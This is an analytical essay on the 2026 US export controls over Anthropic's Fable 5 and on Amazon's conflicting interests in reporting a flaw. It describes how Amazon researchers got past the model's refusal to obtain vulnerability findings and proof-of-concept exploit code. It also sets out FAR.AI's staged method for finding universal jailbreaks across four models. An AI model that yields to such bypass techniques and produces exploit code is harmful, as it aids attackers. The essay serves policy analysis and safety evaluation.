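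A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable 5 user sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The weights are the technology itself, so an Anthropic employee who works directly with them is in a different position. The order may therefore have been unsound for nearly everyone in the country except some of Anthropic's engineers.

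Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to recover something like the original source code. If the possibility of this slow and difficult reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

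Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, under which individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, whatever their answers contained, and did not name any controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, which might have given Commerce a simpler option, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

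Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the policy institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The order might also have conflicted with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

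Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, had also questioned the procedure. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 18 June 2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. One question was whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. S&P Global reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, had later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

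### Did the government ask Amazon, or did Jassy volunteer?

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the flaw on a pre-scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a different account, saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026) relayed that account in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* and added that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request.

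Both accounts could be true. Officials might have asked for feedback before the call, or Politico's source might have meant the moment when officials sent Jassy on to Bessent. But Amazon bears more responsibility if it raised its partner's flaw unprompted, because a supplier answering a government's question has less choice about what to disclose.

Amazon's public statement doesn't settle this. Its spokesperson said governments seek the company's advice on security risks, which fits Politico's version, but spoke only in general terms and added that "we don't share the details of these discussions". The statement doesn't confirm whether Jassy spoke to Bessent, what he said or who asked first. Reuters noted that Amazon had not even confirmed talking to officials about Anthropic's models.

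The Information first reported Jassy's calls, citing two people familiar with the conversations, according to GeekWire. The Wall Street Journal then reported that he had spoken to Bessent. Anthropic has publicly confirmed part of the story. On 12 June it mentioned only a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but on 30 June it said Amazon researchers had written the report and that the order came after the government learned of it. This is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts, although Anthropic did not describe how the report reached the government.

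### Did Anthropic refuse to repair the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often criticised Anthropic, gave the administration's version on X on 13 June. According to a Reuters report on GDN Online, he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei "refused", and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first dismissed the flaw as "not a real issue" and would do nothing about it. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

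A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mostly addressed how serious the issue was. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that this should not be grounds for recalling a model. Politico reported that Amodei made the same argument to officials by phone.

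The two sides agree on more than Sacks' post suggests. Both accept that officials asked Anthropic to act, that Anthropic argued the flaw was minor, and that the models stayed online until the letter arrived. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the models voluntarily. It is much less certain that it also declined to fix them, because an official who wanted a fix that afternoon could easily have mistaken Anthropic's argument that the flaw was minor for a refusal.

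It is also unclear what fix would have satisfied the government. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no lab knows how to build. A narrower fix was possible, but Anthropic and the agencies did not agree on one until the end of June. Anthropic could have switched the models off within 90 minutes on 12 June, but it almost certainly could not have fixed them to the standard the agencies later applied.

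The accounts conflict most directly over how much warning Anthropic had. One official described hours of talks early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's statement that the demand came at 1 p.m. and without details. The House members asked Lutnick when any part of the government first raised concerns with Anthropic, which call records could quickly establish, and whether the company had been given the facts and a chance to respond.

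### What was already in motion before Jassy's call?

The administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over who could use Mythos. The White House told Axios it made the threat after learning that Anthropic had given access to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic cut off the company's access without any such threat.

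The Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, traced the dispute to Anthropic's list of organisations that were to get Mythos. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111, many of them overseas, and the administration approved them. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the firm as SK Telecom, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

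The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, when Jassy warned the administration, one powerful agency already wanted the measure that Lutnick took a day later. But the Post's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* noted the story's own disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. Because the story makes Amazon's call look less decisive, readers have reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, and the White House's own account of its earlier threat provides some.

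Evidence of a more specific Chinese connection is thin. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Nolan described Albergotti's report differently, as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

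Officials therefore worried both that the wrong organisations had Mythos and that anyone might get past the safeguards on Fable 5. The ban on foreign nationals and the military-intelligence provision fit the first worry better, while the repair that the agencies demanded fits the second. Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which also suggests that Amazon's warning played a part. Most likely, the warning determined when the government acted, and the earlier dispute had already made export controls the most readily available tool. The administration might have restricted Mythos without Jassy's call, but it would have had less reason to withdraw Fable 5 that week.

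When Representative Pramila Jayapal questioned him at the July hearing, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

His answer is consistent with the other accounts, because a call can prompt an evaluation without being the formal basis for an order. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. If those tests concerned Amazon's finding and came before the order, officials had about a day to complete them.

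## Was Amazon's finding sound, and who was placed to check it?

Amazon's conflict of interest is a reason to check its report, but it does not settle whether the report is true. Amazon's researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. People arguing about the report often conflated the claim that a safeguard failed with the claim that the failure was dangerous. Anthropic accepts most of the first claim and rejects the second.

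Either claim is hard to test because Amazon has kept the report private. It was not public in June, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026), and no published version seems to have appeared since. Outside Amazon, the known readers are Anthropic, the US government and Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked for an opinion.

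### Did a safeguard fail?

Fable 5 refused the researchers' first, direct request, according to Moussouris, and they then found another way to get the work done. They had the model find vulnerabilities in at least four pieces of software, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*. In one case, the model also wrote exploit code of the kind security experts call a proof of concept. Amazon's concerns centred on this code, according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can also build on them.

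Moussouris adds that the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers. That makes the results easy to score, since the researchers knew the right answers. It also means the report does not show Fable 5 finding a flaw that nobody knew about, which is what officials feared most from a model of this kind.

After restoring the model, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. They should block exploit development and any search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They should block only some searches for vulnerabilities that other models can find, and they should allow ordinary repair work. Most of what Amazon obtained therefore fell into a grey area, but the proof of concept looks like something the classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic published the list after the dispute and could have written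 it in its own favor, so it is significant that the proof of concept still appears to fall under the rule on exploits.

Anthropic nevertheless calls the finding a borderline case. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A prompt that gets past the classifiers may therefore obtain only material within that margin, and Anthropic believes that is all Amazon got. On this view, a safeguard failed but nothing dangerous came out. Whether Anthropic is right depends on what else the technique would have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it has not given the evidence for this.

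### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with less capable models. Anthropic found that several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight models, five of its own and three from other developers, and all eight reproduced the proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

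No one had more to gain from this result than Anthropic. Its newest products were offline, and it had been telling officials since 12 June that the flaw was minor. But making the result up would have been risky. The government had Amazon's report and the other models were on general sale, so any competent tester at CAISI could have repeated the comparison.

The comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, though, and those may have been easy. Some of the flaws were public, so descriptions of them might have been in the weaker models' training data. If a weak model can produce the same output, that output gave an attacker very little. But the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced if someone had used the same technique on harder code, where it should outperform the others.

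### The outside reviewer

Moussouris is well qualified to judge because she founded and runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards on the subject. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had made defensive requests and received defensive help. She argued that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that this doesn't count as getting past a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

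She had interests of her own. Anthropic chose her, and she does not say in her post whether it paid her. Her business depends on defensive security work. She had also spent years winning exemptions for that work under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and technology with military uses, so she was unlikely to welcome a new export control. But she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. Axios reported that officials responded by calling her a "radical Democrat". Whether her technical argument and Amazon's finding are right does not depend on her politics or Amazon's shares.

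She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic says its new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. If so, she was wrong about the first part, though Anthropic measured this itself and the figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not jailbreaks in general. She was right about the second part, since the classifier also blocks more requests that are harmless. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection is worth it.

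The repair may bring little benefit. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the proof of concept. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards block the request, the repair mostly moves this work to a weaker model that can also do it, while interrupting programmers who meant no harm. The repair helps more if Anthropic's tests understated what the technique could unlock, because it then keeps attackers from using Fable 5's stronger abilities.

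### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June. The number soon passed 100, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, and Axios later reported nearly 150. They included the chief executive of Sophos and a co-founder of Veracode, which are both security companies.

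The signatories argued that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. They said that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could do the same work, and that Amazon had unlocked secure code review, which nobody should class as an offensive ability. They also said that Fable 5 was unusually strict, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. On launch day, security workers had joked online about how many ordinary defensive tasks it refused.

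Most of the letter's signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had, and that her colleagues were staking their reputations on the belief that nothing in it could justify the order. The number of signatures therefore adds nothing to what is known about the report. The letter is better evidence about the other models, because many signatories use them at work and could judge from experience what they can do. Those signatories also had an interest in the outcome, since the order had just taken away a tool they wanted.

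A critic's blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, pointed out that Moussouris and three other signatories had put their names to an April paper warning security leaders about the dangers of the Mythos era. In June they called the same abilities commonplace. The two positions are compatible if other models caught up in the meantime, or if the April paper used Mythos as a label for a wider change. Still, the letter would have surprised someone who had read only the April paper.

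### What did CAISI and the NSA conclude?

Only the government's testers could examine both the report and the model and had no commercial stake in either. The public knows their conclusions only secondhand. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes.

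The accounts can be reconciled. Safeguards can stop nearly every attack and still have one known gap, and testers who admire them overall may insist that the developer close it. The official was also describing the first repairs, while Anthropic was referring to the new safeguards that the agencies finally accepted. The word "extraordinarily" fits less easily when applied to the old safeguards, which the same government had treated as a reason for emergency controls. Anthropic had good reason to pass on CAISI's most flattering remark, the official had good reason to show that the government's intervention had improved something, and neither gave a test result.

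CAISI was also not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the order, so a finding that the flaw was trivial would have embarrassed its superiors. It also had a long working relationship with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI and its British counterpart had earlier found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden tasks, in the company's safeguards and helped strengthen those safeguards. That history suggests CAISI had the skill to judge Amazon's finding and was willing to tell Anthropic bad news. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon found anything, so it already had a position to defend.

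### The case for acting before anyone knew

Officials had to decide on 12 June, before most of these checks had taken place. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days, so could foreign adversaries. Anthropic's own description supports their concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model underneath. The safeguards were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public, and officials had just learned of a gap in the safeguards without knowing how large it was.

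Under that kind of uncertainty, a pause can be right even if the flaw will probably turn out to be minor. Suppose a successful attack on the banking system would do a hundred times as much harm as taking the models offline for a few days. Then even a 2% chance that leaving them online would lead to such an attack justifies the pause. Officials can also reverse a pause, but they cannot take back what an attacker has already learned. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access itself.

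This argument would also justify withdrawing almost any other powerful model, since no developer can promise unbreakable safeguards and a report like Amazon's could arrive about any of them. The administration answered that only Anthropic's models were capable enough to make a jailbreak a national security matter. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. But that answer concerns what Fable 5 could do at its best, while Anthropic and the signatories were making a claim about what Amazon had actually got out of it. Officials could have tested that claim within hours by giving the same code to a few public models.

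The case for haste also weakens with time. It supports a pause while someone establishes how serious the flaw is, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, partly because there was no routine for making that assessment. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in late June that the government needed a standing process to collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours regulating AI, likewise told CyberScoop that such restrictions should follow "clear rules and consistent standards".

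### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tried three models, all Anthropic's. Such a test can show that Fable 5 had a weakness, but not whether the weakness was unusual. Even a tester who reports only true findings can leave a false impression by choosing which company's product to test.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four developers' leading models with the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five types of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They then prepared 1,500 ways of disguising a request, mostly by combining techniques that were already public. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other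 500.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it for that area if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then tested those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area. The researchers also estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

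| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For cyber requests alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because the automated scoring missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks when checked against human judgements on 600 answers, but wrongly flagged only about 2% of the failed ones.

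The results don't contradict Amazon's. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so their results don't show how the June version would have done. They also counted only jailbreaks that worked across most of an area. If Amazon's technique was as narrow as Anthropic says, it would have been excluded early and Fable 5 would still have scored zero. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but work better against strong safeguards.

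The comparison revealed differences between models that testing Fable 5 alone could not have shown. The June order covered only Anthropic's models. A month later, one of them tied for the strongest safeguards of the four, while a rival's could be broken for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model largely determines how well the public is protected.

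Officials could accept the ranking and still worry most about Fable 5. The danger from a jailbreak depends on how easily someone can break the model and on what the model can do once broken, and FAR.AI measured only the first. It checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker. If Fable 5 is far better at hacking than Grok 4.5, one jailbreak of Fable 5 could do more damage than many easier jailbreaks of Grok 4.5.

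FAR.AI sells no rival model, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. It does red-teaming work for leading AI developers. It also secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, mostly from philanthropic and research organisations, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One of the main funders was the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That funding evidently did not get Google a good score. FAR.AI's researchers also published their methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them, which Amazon has not done. They did not test Amazon's own Nova models, and by Moussouris' account neither did Amazon's researchers.

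## In which direction do a provider's interests push its judgement?

Amazon's conflict of interest alone does not show whether the company was more likely to exaggerate the flaw in Fable 5 or to play it down. A cloud provider has incentives to do either, and which is stronger depends on what it owns and sells.

Owning shares in a lab and earning income from hosting it both give a provider reason to play down risks. If a lab's newest model turns out to be unsafe, its investors' shares lose value and its hosts and resellers lose sales. Amazon had a lot to lose in June 2026. A week before Jassy's calls, Fortune singled out Amazon and Google as early investors likely to "win big" from Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic also accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). When AWS sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for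 the computing and gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes in the newsletter post *AI*.

Other interests push a provider to play risks up. A provider with its own models may win customers when a lab's model goes offline, and a lab in trouble may accept worse terms in its next contract with the provider. If hackers exploit a flaw that the provider knew about, its customers might sue. Officials who learn that the provider kept quiet about a flaw may give their next contract to another company. A provider that worries about lawsuits or losing government contracts will usually find it safer to report too much than too little.

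### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a host owns 10% of a lab worth $900 billion and finds a flaw in the lab's newest model. It expects that if it tells the government, officials will take the model offline for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, and that investors will then value the lab 1% lower. The host's shares would lose $0.9 billion:

10% × $900 billion × 1% = $0.9 billion

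The host also earns $10 billion a year from hosting the lab, at a profit margin of 30%. If all of that income stops for 19 days, it loses about $0.16 billion in profit:

$10 billion × 30% × 19/365 ≈ $0.16 billion

Reporting the flaw is therefore profitable only if it brings the host more than about $1.06 billion in other gains. A large provider could recover that much if the weakened lab agreed to pay just over 1% more on a $100 billion computing contract, or if grateful officials gave the provider $3.6 billion of extra work at the same 30% margin.

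A rival developer that owns no shares in the lab and doesn't host it loses no money by reporting the flaw. If the shutdown brings it customers worth $50 million in profit, it keeps that profit even if the flaw later turns out to be trivial. Its only reason to hold back is that a false alarm could damage its reputation with officials, who may then ignore its next warning.

Suppose the host also owns 5% of a second lab worth $800 billion. If a warning about the first lab sends customers to the second and raises its value by 3%, the host gains $1.2 billion there, which more than covers its losses on the first. But if the warning convinces investors that every powerful model has the same weakness, the second lab may fall by 1% too, and the host loses another $0.4 billion.

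| Who reports the flaw | Loss on the first lab's shares | Loss on hosting | Change in second lab's shares | Total before other gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host with 10% of the lab | $0.90bn | $0.16bn | – | −$1.06bn |
| Rival with no stake | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Host with a second lab that rises 3% | $0.90bn | $0.16bn | +$1.20bn | +$0.14bn |
| Host with a second lab that falls 1% | $0.90bn | $0.16bn | −$0.40bn | −$1.46bn |

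Most of the first host's loss comes from the assumed 1% fall in the lab's value. If investors expected a quick repair and marked the lab down by only 0.1%, the host's total loss would shrink to about $0.25 billion. The estimated hosting loss may also be too high, since a lab with a minimum purchase commitment owes the money whether or not its newest model is online.

The calculation also leaves out what the host could lose by keeping quiet. If hackers used the flaw in an attack that cut the lab's value by 10%, the host would lose $9 billion. Reporting the flaw would then be in the host's financial interest if it lowered the chance of such an attack by 12 percentage points, so an owner can have a purely selfish reason to report.

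In June 2026, Amazon most resembled the host with a second lab. Earlier that year it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the report Parekh quotes. Outsiders can't do the calculation with real numbers because they don't know how much of that money Amazon had paid by June or how far Jassy expected Anthropic's value to fall. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and about $2 trillion in November, so any lasting damage was probably small, but Jassy could not have known that when he spoke.

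### Amazon's possible motives

If Jassy was sincerely worried about security, we would expect him to have told Anthropic as well as the government, and to have worried about similar models from other labs. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. But by Moussouris' account, Amazon's researchers had tested only Anthropic's models, so Jassy had much less evidence about the others. Amazon also gave Anthropic two days at most before going to officials, which could mean that it was alarmed or that it cared little about the consequences for its partner.

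Amazon may also have felt a duty to its own customers. Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that Amazon sold Fable 5 through its Bedrock platform. A provider worried mainly about those customers would probably have limited the model on its own platform first, or warned them. Press accounts of that week mention neither step, though Amazon could have taken either quietly. But limiting Fable 5 on Bedrock would not have protected Amazon's customers from attackers who used the model elsewhere. The customers lost a tool that many security teams valued, so they may not have welcomed the result.

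Good relations with the administration are a more plausible motive, because Amazon's statement linked its advice to governments with its public sector customers. Officials already distrusted Anthropic, which earlier in 2026 had refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about this tension. A supplier trying to please officials would readily tell them about a flaw in Anthropic's model, but so would an honest supplier who happened to be on the phone with them and did not want them to learn later that it had kept quiet.

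Rivalry is harder to support as a motive. Amazon has its own Nova models, and AWS executives worry that too many Amazon products depend on Anthropic instead, according to the report Parekh quotes. Amazon also sells AI agents that find and repair software vulnerabilities, which overlaps with what Anthropic offers through Mythos. But Gizmodo doubted that Amazon could gain much ground by briefly blocking Anthropic. Amazon has struggled to build models as good as Claude, and it uses Claude in its own shopping assistant, coding tool and office software. Jassy's remark about all frontier models also fits badly with a plan to hurt one competitor or help OpenAI.

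Gizmodo preferred the idea that Jassy resented Anthropic's deals with Google and SpaceX, which came less than a month after Amazon's April investment. It suggested that his call may have been "a warning shot" to a partner that was spending too much elsewhere. Another possible grievance is that Anthropic's models became more expensive for Amazon to use when Anthropic renegotiated their agreement earlier in 2026, as two people told The Information for *Amazon Could Pay More for Anthropic Technology Under New Deal*. From 2027, Amazon is to pay for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes, rather than for hours of computing. Amazon denies that its costs will rise, but some of its engineers had already begun distilling Anthropic's models in case prices went up.

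The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has reported hearing Jassy complain about the Google or SpaceX deals. A break between the companies would be better evidence, but none followed. TechRepublic's *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Partnership, Eyeing Up to $25B as Claude Demand Surges* reported Anthropic's April promise to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and that promise was still in place in November. Amazon has considered moving some of its products to OpenAI's models or its own, but it would do that to save money whether or not Jassy was angry.

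Amazon's motive is therefore unproven. The evidence fits a sincere worry and a wish to be useful to officials somewhat better than it fits rivalry or revenge, but much of it comes from people close to Amazon. Jassy looks least calculating in the account where he mentioned the flaw on a call about something else, and both its sources were familiar with the company. Emails from the days before the call could settle the question if someone with the power to demand them did so.

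### How a stake affects honest judgement

Jassy and the researchers could have been honest and still biased. According to Ethical Systems' research overview *Conflicts of Interest*, much of the harm comes from unintentional bias in well-meaning people. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* and argued that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

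An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of its investors, but the company hires the auditor, pays the bill and can end the contract, as Bazerman and colleagues pointed out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. A cloud provider that tests a lab's models is in a similar position, because the lab is also a customer it wants to keep.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether this kind of relationship changes professional judgement. The study gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts. The others read that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with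 21% for the second. If the role made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

The auditors also estimated the correct figures. Those hired by the company gave slightly more favourable estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their role still affected what they approved, even though they had good reason to be careful.

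In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of an invented company, and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came close to $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given it. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million, although their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

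The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some could earn future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. A third experiment, with another 112 people, found the same gap between the two groups of advisers, and a personal relationship with the client made no significant difference to the private estimates. In that experiment, 57% of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

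Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers played made-up roles and that nobody faced the punishment for fraud that a real auditor would. The advisers may also have kept their private estimates close to their public advice to look consistent. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers. The result with professionals is more relevant to Amazon, but it rests on a single experiment and a difference of eight percentage points.

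If Amazon behaved like the auditors, it would have been too lenient with Anthropic, which makes its warning more surprising. But in all three experiments people leaned towards whoever they were working for. Amazon's red-teamers are paid to break models, and they may care much more about that than about their employer's shares in Anthropic. Jassy was speaking to officials whose departments buy his company's services. The volunteers had to act as both advocate and impartial judge, but none of them served two clients who wanted opposite answers, so we can't use the experiments to predict which loyalty will be strongest when a company is investor, host, tester and government adviser at once.

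The experiments suggest that the part of Amazon's report that deserves the closest check is its judgement of how dangerous Fable 5's exploit code was. Even a little ambiguity is enough to let bias in, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. There is little ambiguity about whether Fable 5 wrote exploit code, because anyone with the prompts can look at the answer. How dangerous the code was is much more a matter of opinion, and Amazon's interests could have affected that opinion in either direction.

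### When a warning against interest deserves belief

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects to giving companies any part in these decisions. "In every sport, you have to separate the referee from the team players," he said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. That is a good reason to keep Amazon from deciding what happens to Anthropic's models, but a much weaker reason to ignore what Amazon finds. Amazon had worked with Mythos since April, employs skilled security researchers and found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within two days. If officials listened only to people with no stake in the industry, they would lose many of the people best able to find such gaps.

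A warning may be more credible because it comes from an investor. The Decoder called it unusual, "to put it mildly", for a major investor to turn in a company it part-owns. People rarely say things that cost them money unless they believe them. American courts apply the same reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements as evidence because making them would have harmed the speaker's own interests. David Sacks also relied on Amazon's position when he described the source of the warning as "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, in a post quoted by the Miami Herald.

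Another invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose testers find 100 flaws, 20 serious and 80 minor. A rival with nothing to lose reports 80% of the serious flaws and 40% of the minor ones, so officials receive 16 serious warnings and 32 minor ones. An investor reports 60% of the serious flaws but only 10% of the minor ones, because it won't lower the value of its own shares over something small, so officials receive 12 serious warnings and 8 minor ones. A third of the rival's warnings are about serious flaws, compared with 60% of the investor's.

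The argument fails if the investor has gains that outsiders haven't counted. A host that loses money on its shares in one lab but gains more on its stake in another appears to be speaking against its interest, even though it profits overall. Amazon's interests in OpenAI and in government contracts are reasons to be cautious here.

It also fails if the speaker didn't expect the statement to hurt their own interests. Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls. No US government had ever used them to pull a widely available AI model, and one official told The Information that the order was specific to how Anthropic had responded. Jassy may have expected Anthropic to fix the flaw quietly within days, at almost no cost to Amazon. The people who found the flaw had even less at stake, since red-teamers get credit for a discovery while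 the company's shareholders bear most of the loss.

There is therefore some extra reason to think Amazon's warning is sincere, though less than its billions in Anthropic shares would suggest. An investor who speaks against its own interest probably believes what it says, but that doesn't make it right, since the advisers in Moore's experiments also believed their biased estimates.

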